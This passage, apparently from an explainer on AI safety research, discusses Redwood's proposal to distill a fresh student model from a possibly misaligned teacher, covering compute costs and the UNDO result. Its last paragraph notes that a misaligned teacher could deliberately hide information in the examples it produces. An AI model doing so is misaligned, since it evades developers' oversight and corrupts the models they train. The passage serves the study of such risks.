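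The case depends on distillation taking little compute. Redwood expects it to take very little for skills learned by reinforcement learning, if the student starts from the same base model. It is less sure about pretraining, and does not know whether a developer could reproduce a base model as good as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with a fifth of the original compute. UNDO needed 60–80% of the compute of retraining, which is not encouraging, although Lee and colleagues used ordinary pretraining text instead of examples chosen to teach the student efficiently. A student that needs only some of the teacher's skills should take less compute to train.

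Redwood also warns that a student may infer knowledge that its training examples never state, because the teacher's knowledge shapes those examples. A misaligned teacher could even hide information in them deliberately. Developers may also struggle to predict which knowledge the student will need, and so be tempted to include more.
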